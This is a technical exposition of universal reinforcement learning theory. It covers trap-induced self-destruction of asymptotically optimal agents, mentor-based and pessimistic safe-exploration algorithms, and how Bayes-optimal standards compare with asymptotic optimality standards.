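| Discount weights | Does the theorem allow them? | Can the agent recover from the ten-step walk? |
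|---|---|---|
| $0.9^t$ | Yes | No |
| $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | Yes | Yes |
| $1/t^2$ | No, the horizon grows in proportion to $t$ | Yes |

Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret whenever the environment and the discount function meet these conditions.

The converse is false. Suppose one lever always pays 1 and another always pays 0. An agent that pulls the worthless lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the paying lever at all other steps, isn't optimal in mean, but its regret after a million steps is only 20.

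Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the true environment and acts optimally can have linear regret. Suppose it can either keep collecting 0.45 per step or take a single reward of 1 and get nothing afterwards. If the reward at step t is weighted by 0.5^t, taking the 1 immediately is worth 0.5, while collecting 0.45 forever is worth 0.45, so the optimal agent takes the 1. Over a million steps, it collects a total reward of 1, while an agent that keeps collecting 0.45 gets about 450,000.

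### An agent that must try everything

Traps pose a worse problem than one unlucky guess, because an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it hides treasure. Leike and colleagues made this remark, and Cohen and colleagues turned it into a theorem.

In one environment, a robot drives along a road that keeps returning to the edge of a cliff. Each step on the road gives a reward of 1/2, and driving over the edge gives a reward of 0 forever. A second environment is identical until the robot first drives over the edge, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. As long as the robot stays on the road, it sees the same percepts in both. If it stayed there for good, its value in the second environment would be 1/2 at every visit to the edge, when it could have been 1. A strongly optimal agent can't fall short of the optimal value by 1/2 infinitely often, so it has to drive over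 the edge in the second environment. Since it can't tell the two environments apart before then, it also drives over the edge in the first.

The general result, called the "try everything" lemma, applies to situations that a program can recognise from the history. If such a situation keeps recurring, then with probability 1 a strongly optimal agent carries out every computable plan of any fixed length from that situation infinitely often.

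The result needs one assumption about the true environment $\mu$, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven": the agent's value eventually stays below some bound less than 1. Without this assumption, the agent could already be getting the maximum reward forever and have no reason to try anything else. The assumption still allows high reward. For example, if the environment gives a reward of 1 on ten steps out of every eleven and 0 on the eleventh, then with a discount of 0.9 the value never exceeds 0.95.

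The proof starts with single-action plans. Suppose there were a positive chance that the agent takes this action in the recurring situation exactly $n-1$ times and then never again. Let $\nu_n$ be an environment that behaves like $\mu$ until the agent takes the action there for the $n$th time, and gives reward 1 from then on. This environment is computable because a program for it needs only $\mu$, the test for the situation, the action and the number $n$.

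Whenever the situation recurs after the last attempt, the best attainable value in $\nu_n$ is 1, since one action would unlock it. The agent's value in $\nu_n$ can differ from its value in $\mu$ only because the agent might still take that action later. If it never does, the probability of its doing so later goes to zero, by Lévy's zero-one law. Its value in $\nu_n$ therefore approaches its value in $\mu$, which stays below 1 by some margin. So there is a positive chance that the gap between the best attainable value and the agent's value in $\nu_n$ exceeds a fixed size infinitely often, which contradicts strong optimality.

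Stopping after exactly $n-1$ attempts therefore has probability zero. This is true for every $n$, so the agent never stops.

The result extends to longer plans one step at a time. Having just completed the first step of a plan is a recognisable situation, and we now know that it recurs forever. By the same argument, the agent must take the second step from there infinitely often, then the third, and so on.

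One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous, but he thought it unlikely and never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. Their main theorem is that, for a strongly optimal agent under the No Heaven assumption, every event with probability 1 either happens or becomes inaccessible.

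By the lemma, the agent carries out the plan infinitely often as long as the situation keeps recurring. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing the event, the chance that it hasn't happened after 1,000 attempts is at most about one in 23,000, and this falls towards zero with further attempts.

(Plans with several steps need a little more care, because an agent might break off whenever the danger became visible. It can't do that forever. "The plan is under way and the danger is visible" is another situation that recurs, so the lemma makes the agent continue from there too, provided that a program can recognise the danger.)

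The paper's title comes from applying this to the event "the agent is destroyed". Either the agent is destroyed or it loses the ability to cause its own destruction, and Cohen and colleagues call this loss being incapacitated. They leave "destroyed" undefined because every simple definition has exceptions. For example, if it meant that all future rewards are 0, an agent that had arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine would count as destroyed. The theorem holds for any definition, including "whatever a particular person would call destruction after reading the history".

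Agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic processes were already well known to fall into traps if there are any. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* shows that asymptotically optimal agents do too, even though asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, since it only compares the agent with what is still possible. An online announcement of the paper calls the result "nothing too surprising".

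### How much does the theorem cover?

An event can be inaccessible even if the agent is not paralysed. Suppose each visit to the cliff is less dangerous than the one before, and the chance of a fatal fall shrinks towards zero. Then no fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ bounds that chance from below, so the event counts as inaccessible, although the agent could still die on any visit. The same is true if the agent moves further and further from the cliff, because no fixed plan length is then always enough to reach it. Keeping a fixed distance doesn't help, because a plan of fixed length for driving to the cliff and over the edge is then always available.

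Inaccessibility also doesn't have to be a loss. Cohen and colleagues agree that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. They use the word for advanced agents in the real world, where even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction. An agent without any such means, they argue, must have lost a great deal. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it. An agent in a well-guarded laboratory might be unable to destroy itself and still keep every ability its designers care about.

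The theorem also doesn't specify when the disaster will happen. Asymptotic optimality permits any behaviour during the first trillion steps, and agents that satisfy it can differ greatly in how long they last. Suppose two agents by the cliff are both certain to fall eventually, and both are still alive at step 1,000. If the first drives over the edge with probability $1/t$ at each step $t$, it has a 50% chance of surviving to step 2,000 and a 0.1% chance of surviving to step one million. If the second does so with probability $1/(t\ln t)$, it has a 50% chance of surviving to step one million and a 10% chance of surviving to step $10^{30}$.

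The theorem also requires the opportunities to recur forever. It therefore does not apply to Hutter's choice between heaven and hell, which comes only once, and an agent may well survive a danger that it meets only a few times.

The theorem also applies whether or not the agent is Bayesian or randomises, and however it explores. It requires only a guarantee that holds in every computable environment. If a designer could rule out that cliffs lead to heaven, $\nu_n$ would no longer be in the class and the proof would fail. Ruling out complicated environments isn't enough, because $\nu_n$ is only slightly more complex than $\mu$. Accepting a small permanent error doesn't help much either. On the cliff road the gap in the second environment is 1/2, so an agent with a permitted error of 0.1 must still drive over the edge. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal and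 may stop exploring.

### Agents that are optimal only on average

Cohen and colleagues state a similar theorem for weakly optimal agents, in which an event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. "Regularly" means that the dangerous situation occurs on a share of all steps that doesn't go to zero. A weakly optimal agent can ignore a cliff that it passes only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because shortfalls from optimal value at those steps don't affect the long-run average.

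The published proof is sound for plans of a single action but incomplete for longer ones. It shows that the agent takes the first step of a plan infinitely often, but the argument for the second step needs the agent to do so regularly. Some cases are easy to repair. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1/2 per step, the discount is 0.9, and a plan of seven steps might unlock the maximum reward on the last one. Even if the first six steps give no reward, starting the plan is worth $0.9^6\approx0.53$, so an agent that never completed it would have a gap every time the situation occurred. A plan of eight steps would be worth only 0.48, so the agent has no gap until it starts the plan. It could then start the plan more and more rarely, always turn back before the last step, and still be weakly optimal. Weights such as $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ avoid the problem because any fixed number of steps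 eventually carries almost none of the weight.

Neither theorem covers optimality in mean, the standard Thompson sampling is known to meet. But if the opportunity is there at every step, the same reasoning works for single actions, because a fixed chance of never trying an action again would leave a fixed expected gap from optimal value. Cohen and colleagues say, without proof, that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even if a heaven is within reach.

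### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) give a more specific model of destruction in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI's enlarged class contains environments that may stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the next percept can sum to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, since it can't act again without a percept. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is therefore the worst possible outcome. If we subtract 1 from every reward, death becomes the best possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will seek it.

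An agent can't learn from its own death, so surviving a risk only makes it more confident. If every step carries a 10% risk of death, an agent that survives 20 steps will give the true environment about 12% of its original weight relative to an otherwise identical safe one. AIXI eventually becomes certain that it will survive on its present course, though it may remain convinced that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

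## Can a mentor replace dangerous exploration?

An agent can't learn from its own experience which actions are fatal, but someone else may already know. A mentor is a trusted outside policy, such as a human expert, that the agent can let choose its actions. In Hutter's choice between heaven and hell, every agent that acts alone loses, on average, at least half of the possible reward in one of the two environments. If a mentor knows which action leads to heaven, the agent can ask once and lose nothing.

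An asymptotically optimal agent ends up trying everything, but an agent that only has to match its mentor doesn't need to try things the mentor never tries. It may miss large rewards that the mentor never found, but it doesn't have to risk irreversible mistakes to look for them.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues present Mentee, an agent that leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor, in the same paper as the destruction theorem. Mentee has two posteriors. The first is the usual one over computable environments, which it updates after every percept. The second is over the policies the mentor might be following, which it updates only when the mentor acts. Mentee uses the second to predict how much it would learn by handing over control.

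Let $V_{m,k}$ be the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. This includes information about the mentor as well as the environment. Mentee defers to the mentor with probability

$$\theta=\sum_{m\ge1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\frac{\eta}{m}V_{m,k}\Big\},$$

and otherwise takes the Bayes-optimal action. The rule closely resembles Inq's, but Inq considers the most informative plan, whereas Mentee considers what the mentor would probably do.

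Suppose that, with the two original levers and a weight of 0.3 on environment A, Mentee already knows that the mentor pulls each lever half the time. One pull of the right lever has an expected gain of 0.236 bits, so one step of mentoring has an expected gain of 0.118 bits. With $\eta=1$, the first term of the sum alone gives a deferral probability of 5.9%. If Mentee knew that the mentor always pulled left, it would expect to learn nothing and would never defer.

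Suppose the horizon is bounded and Mentee's classes contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Then, with probability 1, the deferral probability goes to zero, and so does any shortfall of Mentee's value relative to the mentor's. Mentee's value may also exceed the mentor's.

The proof follows Inq's. Both priors have finite entropy, so the expected gain from any fixed number of steps of mentoring goes to zero, and Mentee's predictions for the mentor's policy become accurate. Its predictions for its own policy do too, by on-policy convergence. Let $\pi_B$ be Mentee's Bayes-optimal policy, $\pi_h$ the mentor's policy, and $e$ the larger of the two errors in estimated value. Then

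$$V^{\pi_B}_\mu\;\ge\;V^{\pi_B}_\xi-e\;\ge\;V^{\pi_h}_\xi-e\;\ge\;V^{\pi_h}_\mu-2e .$$

The middle inequality holds because no policy has a higher value in the mixture than $\pi_B$. If both estimates are within 0.01 of the truth, $\pi_B$ is at most 0.02 worse than the mentor's policy. The proof needs a bounded horizon for the same reason as Inq's.

### A grid with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in the AIXIjs software, on a 10 by 10 grid with walls, dispensers and traps. Each dispenser was at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each step. Each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received −30 at every step forever. The mentor moved at random but avoided the traps, whose locations it knew. Mentee considered $15^{100}$ possible mentor policies, one for each way of assigning a non-empty set of allowed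 directions to every tile.

Mentee earned more reward, on average over 20 runs, than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. The three other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The mentor avoided the traps but wandered away from the dispensers. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, with a reported spread of 2.5 percentage points.

The agents' prior probably helped Mentee stay safe. Before seeing a tile, the agents considered it equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. With a one-in-four chance of losing 30 per step forever, a Bayes-optimal agent has good reason not to step onto an unknown tile, even without a mentor. The comparison didn't include a Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor, so it doesn't show how much of Mentee's safety came from the mentor and how much came from the prior.

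With a more hopeful prior, Mentee can walk into a trap. Suppose staying home gives a reward of 0.8 per step. A door leads to a reward of 1 per step forever in nine of ten equally likely environments, and to 0 forever in the tenth. Going through the door is worth 0.9 per step on average, so Mentee goes through it, even if it has watched the mentor walk past a thousand times. The mentor's choices don't make the door seem more dangerous, because Mentee treats its beliefs about the mentor and the environment as independent. If the door is a trap, the guarantee still holds, because the mentor couldn't get any reward there either.

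Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee's exploration is safe but acknowledge that poor generalisation could still lead it to destruction while it exploits.

### Taking only actions the mentor might take

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a stricter rule for a much simpler setting, with finitely many hypotheses about a finite-state Markov decision process. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and how the mentor, here called the advisor, behaves in it. So if the advisor avoids a door, that can be evidence that the door is dangerous.

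In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that reduce the value attainable in the long run, and it must take an optimal action with probability greater than some fixed $\epsilon$. Such an advisor can still perform poorly. In a bandit problem, for example, no action does lasting harm, so an advisor that pulls levers at random meets both conditions.

The agent is a cautious Thompson sampler:

1. It draws a hypothesis and follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for a fixed number of steps.
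2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in this state according to every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If not, it delegates the choice to the advisor.
3. It discards hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

Cohen and colleagues say this agent takes only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. The published algorithm is a little more flexible, because it can use its hypotheses to infer what the mentor would do in states where it has never asked for advice.

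The agent can't keep delegating forever because watching the advisor helps it decide between hypotheses. When it delegates an action recommended by the hypothesis it drew, the advisor takes that action with probability above $\epsilon$ under that hypothesis, but never takes it under some other surviving hypothesis. With $N$ hypotheses, the expected number of delegations is therefore at most on the order of $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$, provided the true hypothesis survives. The probability that the agent discards the true hypothesis by mistake is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or 0.9% for ten hypotheses and a threshold $\eta$ of 0.001.

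Kosoy proves that the discounted regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most of the order of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and that the number of delegations typically grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the discount rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth of its value, and the number of delegations grows about tenfold. The agent's settings have to be chosen for a particular discount.

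This guarantee is stronger than Mentee's because it compares the agent with the best policy instead of the advisor, and because it counts losses from the first step, so falling into a trap would violate it. But the bound is loose. With ten hypotheses, two actions, $\epsilon=0.1$, small recoverable mistakes and the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, the bound falls below 0.1 only once $1-\gamma$ drops to about $2\times10^{-12}$. The horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is then about half a trillion steps.

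### Planning for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that works with any countable class of environments and discounts geometrically. At each step, the agent collects the most probable environments until their combined weight exceeds a chosen level $\beta$, such as 0.95. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments.

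In the door example with $\beta=0.95$, the agent has to include all ten environments. The door is worth 0 in the worst of them, so the agent stays at home, which is worth 0.8. With $\beta=0.85$, nine environments are enough, and the one it leaves out may be the trap.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws an environment and a mentor policy from its posteriors and calculates that policy's value in that environment. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, an agent with a worst-case value of 0.3 defers with probability 1/4 when the mentor's calculated value is 0.8. The agent always defers if its worst-case value is 0, meaning that every plan might lead to total loss.

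Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. The environments it considers all come to give the same results for its own policy. If the mentor would still do better, the agent keeps deferring often enough to learn what the mentor's policy would earn, and can then plan to earn as much itself. The proof assumes that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so that a worst-case value of 0 occurs only finitely often.

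The main new result concerns safety. Let $E$ be any event that hasn't happened yet, and let $\mu_E$ be a twin of the true environment that gives zero reward forever once $E$ happens. A dogmatic prior uses the same device, but here the caution it produces is useful. Until $E$ happens, the twin behaves exactly like the true environment, so no evidence counts against it. As long as the twin is among the environments the agent considers, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor.

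The twin can drop out only if its weight falls to $1-\beta$ or below, and the martingale argument for the true environment's weight bounds the probability of that. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)} .$$

If the twin has a prior weight of 0.001, setting $\beta$ to 0.99999 keeps this probability below 1%. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, as long as it is simple enough for the agent's class to contain the twin. It follows that as $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can recognise such actions within the class's limits on time and memory.

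However, the designers can't calculate $w(\mu_E)$ because they don't know $\mu$. Under a simplicity prior, $w(\mu_E)$ is about a million times smaller for an event that takes 20 more bits to describe, so the same protection requires $1-\beta$ to shrink by the same factor. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, which should raise the weight of the true environment. But observations without $E$ don't change the relative weights of $\mu_E$ and $\mu$, so complicated disasters remain harder to exclude than simple ones.

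The theorem also applies to welcome events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves the mentor to be the first to cause almost any event, good or bad. The agent can still outperform the mentor by repeating what works. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half of the time, however high $\beta$ is.

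### Carrying advice to new situations

Mentee and the pessimistic agent need a posterior over a huge class of environments, which nobody can compute in general. Kosoy's proof needs a finite number of states, so the agent could in principle ask about every one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace Bayesian inference with an assumption about similar situations, which they call local generalisation. They assume that using the mentor's action for situation $x'$ in situation $x$, instead of the mentor's action for $x$, changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. For example, if a doctor has advised on a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and $L$ is 0.01 per millimetre, applying the same advice to a 3.1 mm spot adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

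This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, its probability of causing a catastrophe can approach 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many sections. One of two actions is safe in each section, with no pattern from one section to the next. With 10,000 sections and $L=1$, the wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and half that on average. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps gets advice about at most a tenth of the sections. It can only guess in the others, where it makes about 450,000 wrong choices, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

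The mentor's policy therefore has to come from a known class that isn't too rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. For example, suppose the mentor operates on every spot above some unknown size. The class of policies with such a size threshold has VC dimension 1, because none of them operates on the smaller of two spots but not on the larger. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. If an adversary chooses the situations, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

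The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action, partly by asking the mentor at random times. It follows its prediction only if the mentor has already shown that action in a similar situation, and otherwise it asks. Errors are rare because the algorithm learns to predict well, and the similarity check limits the harm from each error, so the total extra risk goes to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows.

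In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the earlier guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They consider Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and possible traps, and assume that the probabilities of the next state also satisfy local generalisation. The earlier guarantee holds for every admissible definition of catastrophe at once, including "the next state is in this set", for any set. The agent's distribution over states therefore stays close to the mentor's. If the agent's and mentor's probabilities of being in any given set of states differ by at most 0.01 at some step, the agent loses at most 0.01 of reward at that step from being in worse states.

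For situations described by $n$ numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}} .$$

The regret compares separate runs of agent and mentor from the same starting point, so an agent that enters hell while its mentor goes to heaven loses a reward of 1 at every later step. The next table leaves out constants and logarithms:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Over a trillion steps |
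|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but if situations have many dimensions, it makes little progress towards this in any realistic time. Plaut and colleagues explain that the agent learns only by asking the mentor and may have to ask about points across the whole space of situations. They expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve the bounds considerably.

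The agent must also measure perfectly how far a situation is from those it has asked about. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. A related worry is that risk may jump abruptly between similar situations. They reply that a good description would place such situations far apart. The agent needs to know only the distances, not the description itself, but finding those distances may require knowing where the dangers are.

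The algorithm imitates the mentor and doesn't use rewards, so unlike Mentee and Kosoy's agent, it has no way to discover that it could do better than the mentor.

### How good does the mentor have to be?

If a mentor has a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe at each step, the mentor survives 10,000 steps with probability 37% and a million steps with probability about $10^{-44}$, so an agent that is nearly as safe as this mentor isn't safe. Plaut and colleagues (2024) say that dangerous applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application.

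The mentor also has to be competent in the situations where the agent asks for help. A driver who never skids may not know how to recover when a self-driving car hands over control mid-skid. Kosoy's theorem assumes that the mentor acts safely in every state, including ones it would never have reached itself. The later algorithm by Plaut and colleagues has less of this problem because it tends to keep the agent in situations that the mentor would also have reached.

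A mentor who can recognise danger could instead watch the agent and block its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues prefer this where it works, since it interferes less with the agent. But they expect that in complex environments, a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are too complicated to stumble upon. The mentor might fail to recognise such a sequence when the agent begins it. Pessimism is meant for this case, because it can stop the agent from beginning the sequence even if nobody knows it is dangerous.

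A mentor may also be unavailable. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn from harm short of catastrophe, as people become more careful about food after food poisoning, but their model doesn't cover this. Cohen and colleagues give the example of parents, who try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck. The child is supposed to learn enough to judge later which unknown dangers to avoid. No one has yet proved how much an agent would have to learn before its protection could end.

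## Should an ideal agent be judged by its own prior or by its eventual performance?

Mentee only has to match its mentor, while Inq has to end up as good as the best available policy. AIXI only has to choose well by its own beliefs. Each agent meets a different standard, so we can't say which is better without comparing the standards.

### A hundred risky arms

Leike and colleagues use a bandit to show how much two of these standards can differ. One safe arm always gives a reward of 0.96. Of 100 risky arms, one always gives 1 and the rest always give 0. The agent considers each risky arm equally likely to be the good one, and the discount is 0.9.

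The Bayes-optimal agent never touches a risky arm. Trying one and returning to the safe arm after a failure is worth only

$$0.01\times1+0.99\times0.9\times0.96\approx0.87 .$$

A longer search doesn't help. Even with only two candidates left, trying one would be worth $0.5+0.5\times0.9=0.95$, which is less than 0.96.

A Thompson sampler never touches the safe arm, because in every environment it might draw, some risky arm pays more. If it draws a new environment at each step, it is equally likely to have any number of failures from 0 to 99 before it finds the good arm. Its initial value is therefore

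$$\frac1{100}\sum_{k=0}^{99}0.9^k\approx0.10 .$$

(If it kept each sample for 44 steps, its initial value would be about 0.01.) After it finds the good arm, it receives a reward of 1 at every step, while the Bayes-optimal agent's value stays 0.04 below the best attainable forever.

Without discounting, the sampler loses 49.5 in reward on average during its search and nothing afterwards. The Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.04 per step, so it falls behind after about 1,240 steps. With a discount of 0.9, the steps after that carry about $10^{-57}$ of the initial weight. For a much more patient agent, with a discount above about 0.9992, the Bayes-optimal policy is to search the risky arms too.

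### The case for the agent's own beliefs

The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value under the agent's own beliefs. This remains true after every history, because the agent keeps choosing the best policy under its updated beliefs. Making the agent explore more would therefore mean making it follow a policy that is worse according to those beliefs.

That request is hard to defend if the test is dangerous. If pulling a wrong risky arm ended all future reward, trying a risky arm would be worth 0.01 at any discount, and the Bayes-optimal agent would be right to stay with the safe arm. Cohen and colleagues had this kind of risk in mind when they called it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

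Genewein and colleagues instead say that AIXI stops exploring because it has become certain enough about its environment. But the agent may be certain only about the results of its own policy. In the bandit, it knows the safe arm's exact reward and that one of the risky arms is better, but not which one. It never tests a risky arm because searching for the better one would lose more discounted reward than finding it would gain.

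### How much depends on the prior?

In the bandit, the safe arm has a value of 0.96 in each of the 100 environments and the sampler's search has a value of 0.10, so the safe arm is better whatever the prior weights. In the class of all computable environments, however, which policy is better can depend entirely on the prior.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure a policy's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

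$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu=V^\pi_\xi .$$

The values are those at the first step. AIXI has the highest possible score, but only because the score is what AIXI maximises. Leike and Hutter examine what happens if the agent and the test use different priors.

First, they keep the test fixed and change the agent's prior. They choose a policy that scores close to the minimum and give AIXI a dogmatic prior that makes it follow this policy. The resulting agent is still an AIXI, but it also scores close to the minimum.

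AIXI can also score badly if the agent stays the same but the prior used to judge it changes. For example, the new prior could put a weight of 0.99 on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Another prior can be chosen so that doing nothing comes within any given margin of the highest score.

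A standard without weights might avoid this problem. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Among the 100 bandits, the sampler's search is not Pareto optimal, because pulling the safe arm does better in all of them. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, but Leike and Hutter show that every other policy is too.

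The proof starts with any policy $\pi$ and a rival assumed to do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two must act differently after some history. We can construct an environment that produces the percepts of this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent acts as $\pi$ would, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because its program only has to store a finite history and one action. The policy $\pi$ does better than its rival there, which contradicts the assumption. For the sampler, an environment that punishes pulling the safe arm first refutes the claim that the safe policy is always better.

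Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike concludes that, for the full class of environments, no optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the prior, so he regards AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues likewise claim only that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, and they acknowledge that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. They also mention the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for systems that have to work in ours.

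### The case for eventual performance

The definition of asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on the prior weights. A Thompson sampler is asymptotically optimal in mean under any prior that gives every environment in the class positive weight, so even a badly chosen prior can't permanently keep it from acting well. Leike calls asymptotic optimality the only nontrivial and objective notion of optimality for the general problem. The criterion still depends on the class of environments and the discount function, but designers don't have to agree on how likely each environment is.

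The drawback of this independence is that any finite number of steps is irrelevant to the standard. Leike and colleagues note that an asymptotically optimal agent can therefore be "arbitrarily lazy". They also see a tension between this standard and discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 44 steps carry more than 99% of the weight, so the agent's goal depends almost entirely on a period that is irrelevant to the standard.

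The standard also favors the wrong agent when pulling a wrong arm ends all reward. The sampler immediately pulls a risky arm and ruins itself with probability 99%. From the second step on, its gap is zero whether it was lucky or not, so it is asymptotically optimal. The agent that stays with the safe arm has a gap of 0.04 forever, so it is not. Leike credits Toby Ord with stating the general problem, which is that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

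### Agents that nearly meet both standards

An agent can sometimes do well by both standards. AIXI's enlarged class contains the mixture $\xi$, so a Thompson sampler can treat $\xi$ as a hypothesis, give it a weight of, say, 0.99, and spread the other 0.01 over the whole class in the usual proportions. Evidence never changes the weight of $\xi$, because $\xi$ makes the same predictions as the agent's overall beliefs. The agent therefore follows the Bayes-optimal policy on 99% of its draws and the optimal policy for an ordinary environment on the rest.

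Leike and colleagues point out that this can bring the sampler's value under its own prior as close to the Bayes-optimal value as we like. The true environment still has positive weight, so the sampler remains optimal in mean. In the original bandit, with a new draw at each step, the results are as follows:

| Weight on the mixture | Initial value | Average steps before finding the good arm | Average total reward lost |
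|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 500 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 5,000 | 250 |
| 0.999 | 0.959 | 50,000 | 2,070 |
| 1 (Bayes-optimal) | 0.96 | Never finds it | 0.04 per step, without limit |

With a weight of 0.9, the sampler gets most of the Bayes-optimal value and loses only 18 more units of reward than the pure sampler. Higher weights add little to the initial value but delay the discovery much more. If wrong arms were fatal, a weight of 0.99 would only postpone the gamble, by about 100 steps on average.

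Kim and Lee prove a connection in the other direction. If a policy is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal in every environment of a class, its value in the mixture eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value from the same history. The following inequality helps to explain why:

$$V^*_\xi-V^\pi_\xi\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,(V^*_\nu-V^\pi_\nu).$$

The inequality holds because an agent that doesn't know the environment can't do better on average than one that does. As evidence comes in, the environments that keep their weight are ones where the policy's gap has become small, so the right-hand side eventually falls to about $\varepsilon$.

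An agent that ends up optimal in every environment also ends up Bayes-optimal, but Orseau's theorem shows that the converse is false. The two standards differ in how much an agent should give up to learn. Once the Thompson sampler has found the good arm, a Bayes-optimal agent with the same history would pull it too.

### Standards in between

Other standards count losses along the way without averaging them under a prior. The next table applies them to the original bandit, where a failed test loses the agent only one reward. The last column covers the class of all computable environments.

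| Standard | Agent that keeps the safe arm | Thompson sampler | Can any agent meet it in the full class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value under the prior | Passes with 0.96 | Fails with 0.10 | Yes, but the prior decides which |
| Asymptotic optimality | Fails, with a gap of 0.04 forever | Passes | Yes |
| Bounded number of steps with a gap above 0.05 | Passes, with none | Passes, with at most 98 | No |
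| Bounded number of steps with a gap above 0.01 | Fails | Passes, with at most 99 | No |
| Sublinear regret | Fails, losing 0.04 per step | Passes, losing 49.5 in total | No |
| Eventually matching a mentor who uses the safe arm | Passes | Passes | Yes, if the horizon is bounded |

To set a limit on the number of bad steps, the designer has to decide how large a loss counts as an error. If a gap of 0.05 is acceptable, the safe agent never errs, while the sampler may err dozens of times. If the acceptable gap is 0.01, the safe agent errs at every step. Leike would prefer finite guarantees of this kind to asymptotic ones, but they are impossible in the full class without further assumptions.

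Regret doesn't need a margin, but it depends on how long the agent runs. Over 100 steps, the safe agent loses 4 and the sampler loses 49.5 on average. Over a million steps, the sampler does far better. Where an agent can recover from its mistakes, sublinear regret is a demanding standard that some agents can meet.

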